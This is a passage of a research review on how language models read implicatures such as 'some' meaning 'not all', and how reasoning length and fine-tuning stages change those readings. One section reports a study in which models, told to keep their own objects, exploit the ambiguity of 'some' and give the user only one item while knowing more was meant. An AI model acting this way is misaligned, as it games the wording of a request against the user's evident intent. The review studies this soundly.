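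Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave both kinds to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but nobody has mowed it. The question was whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got €50, and "no" counted as the "only if" reading. In another item, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, but John is not hungry. The question was whether there is pizza, and the expected answer was "yes".

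People read ordinary conditionals as "only if", the expected reading, more than 88% of the time and gave the expected answer to pizza conditionals 57% of the time. Overall, models gave the expected answer less often for both kinds. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed formal logic, under which we can't infer from an unmowed lawn whether the money will be paid. Eight others read both kinds of conditional as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the expected answer to 97% of the ordinary conditionals and 17% of the pizza ones. Whether a model was open, how it was built and whether it was trained to reason made no reliable difference.

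The twelve logical models are more literal than people, so they under-read. The other eight strengthen "if" even where that makes little sense. A default in Levinson's sense should be cancelled in those cases, so their behaviour looks more like a stored meaning. It is less clear how much they over-interpret compared with people, because only 57% of people gave the expected answer about the pizza, and the accuracy score doesn't separate people who said "no" from those who said they couldn't tell. The models may also have answered more logically because they were asked what was true, not what Mary meant.

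Morosi and colleagues did not vary the question that Mary was answering, although the question affects how people understand "if". In an experiment by Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, a character listened to the sounds of three buttons and said, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants then judged whether the orange button also plays a dog barking. The share who answered "no", the "only if" reading, was 65% when someone had asked which button plays a dog barking, 22% when someone had asked what the blue button does, and 29% after a neutral question. People also understood "if" as "only if" more often when the speaker had tried all the buttons than when she had tried only some.

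By these rates, a model that always reads "if" as "only if" over-interprets after the question about the blue button, and a model that always follows logic under-interprets after the question about the dog. An experimenter could easily translate the videos into text and run the same test on models to see whether the question changes how either group reads "if".

### A literal reading that serves a goal

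A model acting on instructions may respond literally without having missed the implicature, although this report has so far counted literal answers as evidence that a model missed it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to comply with the user but also to keep as many of their own objects as possible. The user then asked for "some" of the objects, such as gold rings. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one. Neither the number of objects the model had (ten or 10,000) nor their price made a difference.

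Choi and colleagues also asked the models separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the fourteen models, including both of those, answered "more than one" every time, so a model can identify what the user meant and still act on the minimal reading. Llama explained handing over a single pencil by saying that "some" is ambiguous and that giving one pencil satisfies the request and lets it keep the rest, though such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

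The experiment contrasts "some" as "one" with "some" as "more than one", so it does not directly test whether models infer "not all". It also lacks a control that Choi and colleagues used in a companion test with ambiguous tax rules and card-game rules, where they reversed the incentives to see whether a model changed its interpretation to suit its goal. The equivalent here would be to tell the model to get rid of its rings. If it then handed over dozens, that would show that its reading of "some" depends on the goal. Most of the Qwen models and the reasoning models derived from them gave more than one object under the original instructions, so not every model adopts the minimal reading when it serves the goal.

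*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) also suggests that models can separate what a speaker said from what they themselves inferred. Three models followed instructions from two speakers, one of whom was easier to follow. Two of the models reported different levels of confidence for the two speakers, but only when they had to infer part of the instruction from context.

Over-reading could also be a learned policy about how to respond. An assistant that treats "It's cold in here" as a request to turn up the heating may have learned that users like help they didn't ask for. An experimenter should therefore ask the model what the speaker meant, ask it separately what it would do, and check whether the two answers differ.

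### Whether models over-interpret in general

Some tests give models little opportunity to over-read. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) had 20 people and two small commercial models choose between a literal and an implied reading for 36 items. People were right 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 86% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 81%. GPT-4o-mini was right on 93% of the items with a literal answer and 81% of those with an implied one, while Gemini was right on 100% and 67%. Neither model made a mistake on the items testing "some", "all" or numbers.

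Each item has two options, so every mistake on an implied item is a literal answer. The literal items typically used a different, plainer sentence, so they don't show what the models do when the same sentence appears in a context that doesn't support the implicature. Some of the mistakes are also debatable. For example, "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board" was supposed to imply that she didn't paint it, but Kang accepts that a reader might leave open whether she did.

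A test with more varied answer options also found models too literal. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models in English and Mandarin on irony, jokes, indirect requests and other non-literal language. The wrong options include literal readings, mistaken inferences and answers only superficially connected to the scene. On dialogue from television comedies, models were more prone to literal errors than native speakers were. This finding applies less to the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged about 93% across all the tasks in each language. Cao and colleagues also turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered their scores, since Kou and colleagues found that thinking improves answers to indirect replies.

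Models can make both kinds of error in the same task. In *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), models had to recognize indirect requests with the help of a picture. They sometimes treated a simple remark as an elaborate hint and sometimes took a real hint literally. They made more errors as the wording gave fewer clues.

The evidence does not show that models over-interpret in general. Many are more literal than people on irony, jokes and ordinary conditionals. But some models read every "if" as "only if", and models also over-read the hidden meanings of questions, though the answer options make it hard to say how often. A fairer test would offer three readings of each remark: the literal one, the implicature that most people draw, and a stronger one that most people reject. The experimenter could then count errors in both directions and compare them with the human rates.

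## Changing how long the model thinks

An experimenter can vary how much text a reasoning model writes before it answers and leave everything else unchanged. Longer thinking gives the model something like the mental resources that memory tasks and deadlines took away in the human experiments. It should raise the enrichment rate if enrichment takes effort (the effort account), and lower it if "not all" is a default that the model checks against the literal meaning.

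Kou and colleagues ran this experiment on 40 open and 7 closed models and published it in October 2026. They also preregistered a third possibility, that thinking amplifies whatever a model is already good at. If so, thinking would make small models more literal and large models less literal.

### The method

In a typical item, the model reads that a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy." It is then shown the statement "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" and answers whether it would conclude that the speaker believes this. "Yes" indicates the enriched reading and "no" the literal one. The item includes no story, earlier question or information about what the speaker knows.

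Kou and colleagues had the same model answer with thinking off, with thinking cut off after a fixed number of tokens, or with natural thinking, which continues until the model stops on its own or reaches 8,192 tokens. For the Qwen3 models, turning thinking off mostly means putting an empty thinking block in the prompt. Some models have no off switch, so they forced an empty block. For GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models, they compared the lowest and highest effort settings.

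They recorded the enrichment rate and, where a model's probabilities were available, the log-odds of the two answers:

$$L = \log\frac{p(\text{enriched} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{literal} \mid x, y)}$$

Here $x$ is the item and $y$ is the thinking text so far. An $L$ of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and an $L$ of −2 means the literal answer is about seven times as probable as the other. This measure can detect a shift too small to change the model's answer.

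### More thinking, fewer implicatures from "some" and "or"

The table shows the change in percentage points from the least to the most thinking. The indirect answers column shows the change in accuracy, and the other columns show the change in the enrichment rate. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Pairs like good/excellent | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
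| Qwen3-4B | −37.2 | −61.6 | −7.7 | −0.4* |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5* |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3* | +3.2* |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +20.8 | +2.5* |

Thinking reduced enrichment of "some", "or" or both in 30 of the 40 open models. It increased enrichment in four others, reduced it only in the yes/no format in one, and made no reliable difference in five. The main item set had only 26 to 33 sentences per word, so the intervals are wide (−41.0 to −16.7 points for "some" in Qwen3-8B). On a larger set of 300 sentences per word, Qwen3-8B's enrichment rate fell by 37.7 points for both words, from 38.8% to about 1% in the case of "some".

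Thinking made the models more literal only in some cases. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10.7 points on metaphors and by 17.5 points on a second set of indirect answers. In one example from that set, someone considering a new job is asked whether they want a challenge and replies that work has been boring. None of the 14 models tested on the second set got reliably worse. This contrast is the best evidence that thinking has a specific effect on how models interpret "some" and "or", and it rules out the explanation that thinking makes them worse at understanding speakers in general.

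Kou and colleagues conclude that the results fit the default account better than the effort account, since inferences that depend on context held steady or improved while two textbook generalized implicatures declined. But Levinson's Q heuristic also covers "good" and "excellent", so "good" should imply "not excellent" by default. Qwen3-8B drew inferences of this kind only 4.9% of the time with thinking off, which left almost none to cancel, and 10.4% of the time with thinking on. The increase brought it slightly closer to people, who drew the inference from "good" about a third of the time in experiments by van Tiel and colleagues. A default account of these models would therefore apply to only a few words.

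### Along a single trace

To find out when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues cut a model's natural thinking trace after 32, 64 and so on up to 2,048 tokens, closed the thinking block there and made the model answer. For "some" in Qwen3-8B, the enrichment rate was 35.8% with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end.

A separate experiment on the smaller item set, in which the model's thinking actually stopped early, showed the same pattern. Compared with no thinking, the rate for "some" was 37 points higher with a limit of 128 tokens, 5 points higher with 512 and 22 points lower with 1,024. An experimenter who compared no thinking only with the 128-token limit would have concluded that enrichment takes effort, but would have concluded the opposite by comparing it only with natural thinking.

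Other models showed different patterns. Qwen3-32B's rate fell without an early rise and was 17 points lower after 128 tokens and 57 points lower at the end. Phi-4-reasoning's rate also fell without rising first, from 61.5% to 9.0%. In Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models in the experiment, the rate fell from 38.4% to zero for "or" but only from 28.2% to 16.7% for "some".

Kou and colleagues call the pattern "entertain, then cancel". By the lenient count described earlier, 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's single traces for "some" follow it, but random variation alone can produce a high figure under that count. If a model had an independent 10% chance of giving the enriched answer at each of eight cuts, 57% of its traces would contain at least one such answer. The average curve is better evidence, because random variation would not make it rise by 16 points and then fall by 51.

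### Whether this is a default

The curve for Qwen3-8B doesn't fit a default account well. Before any thinking, the model gives the "not all" reading in 36% of its answers, so that reading is not its default in the ordinary sense. The effort account also predicts the early rise, at least for the first 128 tokens. One could combine the two accounts and say that the model needs a little thought to reach "not all" and then uses further thought to reject it. That describes the curve well, but it is no longer Levinson's theory, in which the inference takes no effort.

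Qwen3-32B fits the default account better. On the smaller item set, it gave the enriched reading of "some" ("not all") in 65.4% of its answers without thinking and 15.4% with natural thinking, and it showed no sign of needing extra tokens to reach that reading. So the models with the clearest "entertain" phase are not the ones that look most like they compute implicatures by default.

The context-driven account can explain the fall too. A sentence such as "Some teenagers criticize Guy", with no question before it and no information about the speaker, gives a listener little reason to infer "not all". A model that answers at once may answer as if the sentence came from an ordinary conversation, while a model that thinks for a thousand tokens may take into account that the item doesn't describe one. This part of the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from the cancelling of a default.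 Kou and colleagues' scenarios, discussed earlier, do vary the context by changing what the speaker knows, but most of the models' answers barely changed in response.

A third explanation is that long thinking leads models to treat the item as a logic exercise. In one trace printed by Kou and colleagues, the model reasons that "Some elephants are mammals" is correct because "some" means at least one. Kou and colleagues expected words such as "technically" and "strictly speaking" to come just before a change of reading. These words did come just before the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces where the reading changed, and they appeared in 39.1% of the traces where it didn't. The model may still be checking the literal meaning, but the most obvious sign of such a check doesn't support this explanation.

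### What a forced answer measures

Kou and colleagues describe the forced answers as the result of an intervention on the trace, not as a reading of some hidden interpretation. The model would not have answered at that point without the intervention. The first hundred tokens of a trace often only restate the question, so the early rise might come from repeating the words "not all" rather than from working out an implicature.

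Kou and colleagues' results call for caution because something about cutting the trace early affected the sampled answers more than the underlying preference. For pairs like good/excellent, the enriched share of Qwen3.5-9B's forced answers jumped to about 44% within the first 64 tokens, but the log-odds only moved from −2.13 to −1.17, which still made the literal answer about three times as probable as the enriched one. The jump was consistent across two models, so it wasn't noise. Many of the cut traces also produced no valid answer. For "some" in Qwen3.5-9B, 1,163 of 1,800 traces failed at one or more cuts, and Kou and colleagues left them out of the trajectory counts.

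A useful control would insert either the first 128 tokens of a trace about a different sentence or a plain restatement of the question, then force an answer. If the enrichment rate still rises to about 52%, the rise has little to do with the model's reasoning about the original sentence.

### Yes, no and "not necessarily"

In the main experiment "yes" was always the enriched answer, so a model that became more inclined to say "no" would have appeared more literal. To check for this, Kou and colleagues reversed the question so that "no" was the enriched answer, asking whether the speaker's statement still leaves it open that the second statement is true. They also used a three-way format that asked whether, given the first sentence, the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false.

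The table shows how much the results change with thinking in each format. For open models, the first and last columns are for "some", while for closed models, all columns combine several logical words. The average is the simple mean of the first two columns and is only approximate because the item sets differ.

| Model | "Yes" is enriched | "No" is enriched | Average of the two | Three-way choice |
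|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −37.7 | +22.7 | about −8 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −30.4 | −31.7 | about −31 | −10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −11.7 | about −21 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | −15.2 | −3.4 | about −9 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2 | −13.0 | about +3 | −9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8 | +5.0 | about +8 | −1.3 |

Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's large apparent increase in enrichment with thinking came from a growing tendency to say "yes". It also said "yes" more often with thinking when Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence, and it became more literal in the three-way format. DeepSeek-V4 is a weaker counterexample than the first table suggests, because Kou and colleagues tested it only in the yes/no format, where the same bias could explain its rise.

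The reversed question also weakens the evidence that thinking makes Qwen3-8B, the model with the most detailed results, more literal. Its enrichment rate on that question rose by 22.7 points from near zero with thinking. Averaged over the two directions, as the earlier test design recommends, the rate fell by only about eight points. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b are better examples of the shift, since both became more literal whichever answer was the enriched one.

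Kou and colleagues rely on the three-way format to show that the shift in Qwen3-8B is real, and 21 of the 24 models they tested this way became more literal about "some" or "or". However, in this format the model must assume that the first sentence is true and judge whether the second "must be true". The right answer is "not necessarily", even for someone who understands what the speaker meant. A fall of 34 points may therefore show that thinking makes the model better at answering logical questions. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that this format changes the question from what the speaker believes to what follows from the sentence.

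### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues fixed their predictions before the main runs and report both the failures and the successes. The registered test of the default account pooled all the scalar items in their main dataset, and it failed because the pooled rate in Qwen3-14B rose by half a point instead of falling. The separate declines for "some" and "or" are well supported, but the prediction was broader. The researchers also predicted that thinking would make small models more literal and large models less literal, but no model family switched direction with size.

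The researchers also adapted the human memory-load experiments. They turned thinking off, put 2,048 words of unrelated text before the item, and told the model to ignore that text. The enrichment rate for logical words fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B, as the rate also falls in people under memory load, but it rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B. These opposite results in two models of the same family support the earlier doubt about treating distracting text as a memory load.

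The classic sentences from the human experiments were unusable because Qwen3-8B rarely gave the enriched answer, which is to reject them. Even without thinking, it accepted sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" 96.7% of the time, while most adults reject them. Thinking could therefore hardly lower the rate of enriched answers. Experimenters should check this rate with thinking off before choosing items, and avoid any set where it is close to 0% or 100%.

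### Answering early

If the enriched reading appears early in the trace and then disappears, a developer could recover it by using the early answer. Kou and colleagues tried this on two 8-billion-parameter models. When a question asked what the speaker of a sentence with "some" or "or" believes, they used the answer the model gave when made to stop thinking after 128 tokens. For every other question, they kept the normal answer.

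On new sentences, this procedure raised Qwen3-8B's share of enriched answers to 20.5%, from 1.2% after natural thinking. In a DeepSeek model built on the same base, the share rose less, from 2.2% to 8.1%. Accuracy on questions with a literal answer necessarily stayed the same, because the procedure was not applied to those questions. An instruction suited to the task raised the overall score by 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the procedure, but it barely affected the sentences with "some" and "or".

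The scoring counts every enriched answer to these questions as an improvement. That makes sense if the aim is to undo the effect of thinking, but the procedure uses only the form of the question and the speaker's sentence. It would still take the early answer if the speaker had seen only half the results, so in a real conversation it could replace under-interpretation with over-interpretation. Kou and colleagues present the procedure as exploratory. Four other remedies that they had preregistered, including further training, failed preliminary tests.

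### Other evidence that thinking makes models literal

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found a similar decline when the model judged whether "some, but not all" was a true interpretation of "some" in their 46 sentences from telephone calls.

| Model | Accepted "not all", thinking off | Thinking on | Lowered belief after a cancelling remark, off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 30% | 83% |
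| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 80% | 83% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89% | 59% | 67% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 67% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 83% | 87% | 93% |

The Qwen3 models were limited to 512 tokens of thinking. When Kou and colleagues removed that limit for Qwen3-8B, acceptance fell further, to 65%, and sensitivity to cancelling remarks rose to 94%. So thinking also helped the model detect when a speaker had withdrawn "not all", which a listener should do on either account. If the model had only become more literal, it would have inferred "not all" less often and had fewer inferences to withdraw.

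With thinking off, Qwen3-8B accepted the "not all" interpretation every time on the telephone sentences, compared with 38.8% of the time on the invented sentences, such as those about teenagers. The telephone sentences are more natural, but the question is also different, and in the earlier control, many models accepted these interpretations even without the sentence. So even with thinking off, the same model can appear to compute implicatures by default or to read mostly literally, depending on the test.

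Researchers noticed a link between reasoning and literal answers before reasoning models were common. In *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave five models 120 short Korean scenes. In one, Cheol-su is practising the violin and Yeong-hee remarks that her dog plays it better. The model had to choose between the intended meaning, a literal one and two other wrong ones. Adding the Korean for "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4's score from 81% to 77% when the prompt had no examples, and from 89% to 84% when it had four worked examples. Without examples, the phrase improved the score of only one model, LDCC-Solar, a small Korean one.

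Park and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a bias towards literal meanings. But they also report that models that reasoned step by step often chose several options when given four examples, so part of the decline may come from failing to choose a single answer. Their scenes also test particularized implicatures, on which Kou and colleagues mostly found improvements. Both papers find that reasoning can make a model more literal, but they differ on which implicatures this affects.

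The test by Cao and colleagues suggests one way to reconcile them. Step-by-step reasoning may help with short indirect replies but make mistakes about other implied meanings more likely to be literal. Across their eight models, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on short indirect replies by 4.5 percentage points. On other tasks, including irony, metaphor and jokes, it slightly raised the proportion of errors that were literal. Prompts about the speaker's state of mind lowered that proportion, which suggests that what a model reasons about matters as well as how long it reasons.

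### What the model thinks about

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave several models 520 questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite deceit and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. They prompted the models to answer immediately, to think step by step, or to reason from a summary of either Grice's theory or relevance theory. Every model scored between 3.2 and 9.6 points higher with the summary of Grice's theory than with the better of the immediate and step-by-step prompts.

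The length of the model's output correlated only weakly with its accuracy (0.21). Sato and colleagues also tried summaries of invented theories, including one in which the meaning of an utterance depends mainly on the physical distance between speaker and listener. None of these summaries did better than those of real theories. However, naming the distance theory without summarizing it often helped more than naming a real one, so short prompts may help by hinting that there is something to interpret. None of the questions tested "some".

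Kou and colleagues tried something similar with "some". They started the model's thinking with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, and compared it with equally long sentences about reasoning carefully or about what the words strictly entail.

| Enrichment rate for "some" | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 29.5% | 65.4% | 39.7% |
| Natural thinking | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.3% |
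| Starts with careful reasoning | 2.6% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Starts with strict entailment | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Starts with the speaker's intention | 12.8% | 29.5% | 44.9% |

Kou and colleagues had predicted that the sentence about intention would recover at least half of the enrichment lost to thinking. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised enrichment by more than thinking had lowered it. In Qwen3-32B, it recovered less than a third of the loss, and in Qwen3-8B, it did not clearly recover more than the sentence about entailment did.

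Training can also change what a model thinks about. *PragReST* (2026) trains models to consider what else a speaker could have said, which is the first step in deriving "not all". In Kou and colleagues' test, the PragReST-trained Qwen3-8B read "some" as "not all" 19.2% of the time with natural thinking, while the original model never did. *Understand the Implication* (2025) reports that training on written explanations of implied meanings helps models recover them. A model can therefore think at length and still go beyond the literal meaning. The shift toward literal readings seems to depend on what a model has learned to do with the extra tokens.

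### Varying thinking and context together

To distinguish the accounts, an experiment should vary both the context and how long the model thinks. The scenes from the earlier test design would work, with Dana replying "Some of the tests passed" either to "Can we release?" or to "Is the test program working again?" The rates below are invented and show what three kinds of model might do.

| Invented model and context | Thinking off | 128 tokens | Natural thinking |
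|---|---|---|---|
| Default, cancelled by context: release | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Default, cancelled by context: test program | 88% | 70% | 35% |
| Context-driven: release | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Context-driven: test program | 40% | 36% | 32% |
| Strict logic: release | 80% | 55% | 4% |
| Strict logic: test program | 78% | 52% | 3% |

With natural thinking, the first two models give nearly the same answers, so the experimenter has to use the earlier columns to tell them apart. The default model starts with almost no gap between the contexts and develops one as it thinks, while the context-driven model has a gap from the start. The third model ends up reading "some" literally whatever Dana's colleague wanted to know. If the experiment had included only the question about the test program, this model's shift to the literal reading would have looked like the cancellation of a default.

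## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A model that infers "not all" from "some" may have learned to do so during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or during post-training. Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. An experimenter can give each checkpoint the same sentences and see when the reading changes.

The prompt and the measure also have to stay the same, since changing either can change the enrichment rate even if the model is the same. This is difficult with base models because they continue text instead of answering questions. One solution is to put a few solved examples before each item and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers. The examples should use sentences such as "Only some of the tests passed", where the answer doesn't depend on an implicature. Otherwise they could teach the model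 the reading the experimenter wants to measure.

The experimenter also needs to know which checkpoint the fine-tuning started from. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 assistant as if it had been fine-tuned directly from the base model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), it started from a version that the developers had already fine-tuned on thinking traces, so a comparison with the base model covers two rounds of fine-tuning. *Coopshift* (2026) notes a similar problem with InternLM2, an open model with two pretrained releases. The fine-tuned version did not start from the release that had extra pretraining.

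### How the reading of "some" changes between stages

Kou and colleagues scored the checkpoints of several models with thinking off, using one prompt with four examples. The table shows the percentage of enriched readings, with accuracy on indirect answers in the last column. Tülu-3 is a post-training recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1, and the distilled Qwen model was trained on a larger DeepSeek model's reasoning traces.

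| Checkpoint | "Some" | "Or" | Pairs like good/excellent | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 75.6 | 74.7 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| Then fine-tuned on thinking traces | 39.7 | 50.5 | 5.3 | 76.8 |
| Then preference tuning | 53.8 | 48.5 | 4.6 | 75.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning (final) | 32.1 | 42.4 | 4.4 | 74.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B base with reinforcement learning only, mathematics | 78.2 | 77.8 | 38.9 | 67.7 |
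| OLMo-3-7B base with reinforcement learning only, mixed tasks | 94.9 | 82.8 | 51.4 | 68.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 43.6 | 31.3 | 19.6 | 69.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, final | 24.4 | 16.2 | 34.4 | 70.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 46.2 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 76.5 |
| Then preference tuning | 14.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 41.0 | 7.1 | 32.9 | 66.7 |
| Distilled Qwen | 85.9 | 65.7 | 46.8 | 73.7 |

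The OLMo-3 base model shows that text prediction alone can produce a high enrichment rate. Most of the decline in OLMo-3 came with fine-tuning on thinking traces. In Tülu-3, the rate for "some" fell by 32 points during preference tuning and was 14.1% after the reinforcement learning that followed.

The distilled Qwen model was also trained on thinking traces, yet its rate was twice that of its base model, so such training does not always make a model literal. Kou and colleagues treat this comparison as secondary because the two models differ in more than one stage of training.

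They had predicted that the literal reading would come from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which might reward strict deduction. This training left the rate unchanged or raised it when applied directly to the OLMo-3 base model. But when it followed the other two stages, the rate fell from 53.8% to 32.1% during reinforcement learning. Perhaps it strengthens a tendency toward literal readings that began in earlier fine-tuning.

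These figures for "some" appear to come from only 26 sentences, so even the 36-point fall in OLMo-3 has a margin of error of about 25 points if we treat the two stages as separate samples. The 14-point rise during its preference tuning could easily be chance.

A change in how readily the model answers "yes" could also explain some of the decline, since "yes" is the enriched answer in Kou and colleagues' main question format. Asking the reversed question at every stage would check for this.

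Kou and colleagues call their results across training stages correlational. Developers change both the data and the training objective between stages, so the comparison can't show which change affected the rate. It also doesn't test sensitivity to context. The sentences appear without any surrounding conversation, so a model that had learned to infer "not all" only when a conversation called for it would also show a lower rate.

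Checkpoints can still reveal changes that tests of the finished model would miss. At the preference-tuning stage, thinking lowered OLMo-3's implicature rate for "some" by 32.1 points, but by the end of training, its effect was under three points. An experimenter with only the final version could wrongly conclude that the model keeps its implicatures under thinking, when it had already lost many of them even without thinking.

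### Better at indirect answers, more literal about "some"

Fine-tuning OLMo-3 nearly halved the rate for "some" but raised accuracy on indirect answers by about ten points. Earlier research on post-training mostly measured indirect answers, so its conclusions about "pragmatic understanding" may not apply to "some".

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested now-outdated models on 600 exchanges. In one, Esther invites Juan to her party on Friday, and he answers only that he has to work. A model's answer counted as correct if it gave "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes". People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would give 50%.

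| Type of model | Accuracy without examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Base models | 51–61% |
| Fine-tuned on dialogue | 53% |
| Fine-tuned with one instruction for each dataset | 56–61% |
| Fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example | 60–82% |

Ruis and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with separate instructions for each example was probably what helped. They could not be certain, because most of the models tuned this way were commercial and their training was unpublished. Their best evidence came from two models from the company Cohere that differed only in this fine-tuning. Without examples in the prompt, the base model scored 58.5% and the tuned one 60.2%. With five examples, the scores were 65.1% and 75.4%, so most of the difference between the models would not have appeared in a test without examples. Examples with random labels helped the tuned model just as much,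 which suggests that the examples mainly showed it how to answer.

Base models have improved since then. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on OLMo-2 base models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They scored 71.7%, 70.5% and 75.5%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. So models now gain some ability to interpret indirect answers from text prediction alone.

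Yu and colleagues compared 22 models in their main experiment, including base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of the same models. Each item gave two replies to the same remark. For example, when asked "Are you going to the gym?", one speaker admits to slacking off lately and another replies "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models explained what each reply was meant to convey and why someone might prefer it. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations from 1 to 10 against reference explanations that GPT-4o had written and three of the researchers had approved.

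Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6 on average, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the preference-tuned version of every model to the version before it. Supervised fine-tuning usually helped too, but for the largest OLMo-2 model, the judge preferred the base version to the supervised fine-tuned one 56.7% of the time.

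These scores partly measure how well a model writes explanations. Preference tuning trains a model to produce answers that judges prefer, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model interprets speakers better. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4.1, but they may also have rewarded better writing.

The two kinds of measure diverge widely for Tülu-3-8B. Yu and colleagues' judge preferred the preference-tuned version's explanations 68% of the time, while Kou and colleagues found that preference tuning reduced "some, but not all" readings from 46.2% to 14.1%. Preference tuning may therefore make a model better at explaining what people mean but less likely to infer "not all", so experiments on scalar words should test those words directly.

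### Changing the reading on purpose

*PragReST* describes a training method in which a model produces its own examples. Qwen3-14B wrote 6,000 short situations with questions about them, and the researchers kept the half it rated most highly. The model then answered those questions with an instruction to compare what the speaker said with what she could have said. The researchers removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model on 2,759 traces whose answers it had judged correct. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers it judged correct.

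This raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by an average of 5.5 points on three tests. On Ruis and colleagues' exchanges, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 86.5%. A control version with the same stages but a general instruction to reason about meaning raised average accuracy by 3.0 points, so comparing alternatives accounted for somewhat less than half of the improvement.

The training may not teach a model when to leave an implicature out. On one test, literal errors fell from 30 to 15, but inferences unsupported by the situation did not become less common. The researchers had filtered out questions that the model could answer without reasoning about implied meaning, so it had few chances to learn that a literal reading can be right. When Kou and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version with natural thinking, it enriched "or" 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model, but their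 sentences don't show whether it did so in the right contexts.

An experimenter can also try to change the reading without further training. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, worked with the lists of numbers by which a model represents a sentence internally. Cho took the representations of "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and used the difference between them as a direction, $v$. The next step was to move the representation $h$ of the sentence with "some" along it:

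$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far the representation moves. Cho counted the reading as enriched if $h'$ was more similar to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence.

Across 121 scalar pairs and four open models, enriched readings were rare before this change. Using the same $\alpha$ for every pair made them common but erased the differences between pairs. The correlation with the original order was between −0.02 and 0.05. Cho then used five values of $\alpha$, with the largest for pairs like some/all and the smallest for pairs like intelligent/brilliant. This raised the correlation to between 0.27 and 0.39.

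Much of this result follows from the procedure. Moving a representation towards "not all" makes it more similar to a "not all" sentence, and Cho chose the grades to match how often people draw each implicature. Cho also changed the representations after extracting them from the models, so the models never answered questions with the altered representations. The study is more useful as a warning that a uniform push towards enrichment can erase scalar diversity. Fine-tuning that had this effect would make a model infer "not excellent" from "good" as readily as "not all" from "some", which people do not do.

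### An experiment with checkpoints and contexts

To find out what post-training does to implicatures, an experimenter should measure how each stage changes the effect of context. Let $R_t$ be the enrichment rate at stage $t$. The gap between contexts and its change at the next stage are

$$D_t = R_t(\text{supporting}) - R_t(\text{non-supporting}), \qquad \Delta_t = D_{t+1} - D_t.$$

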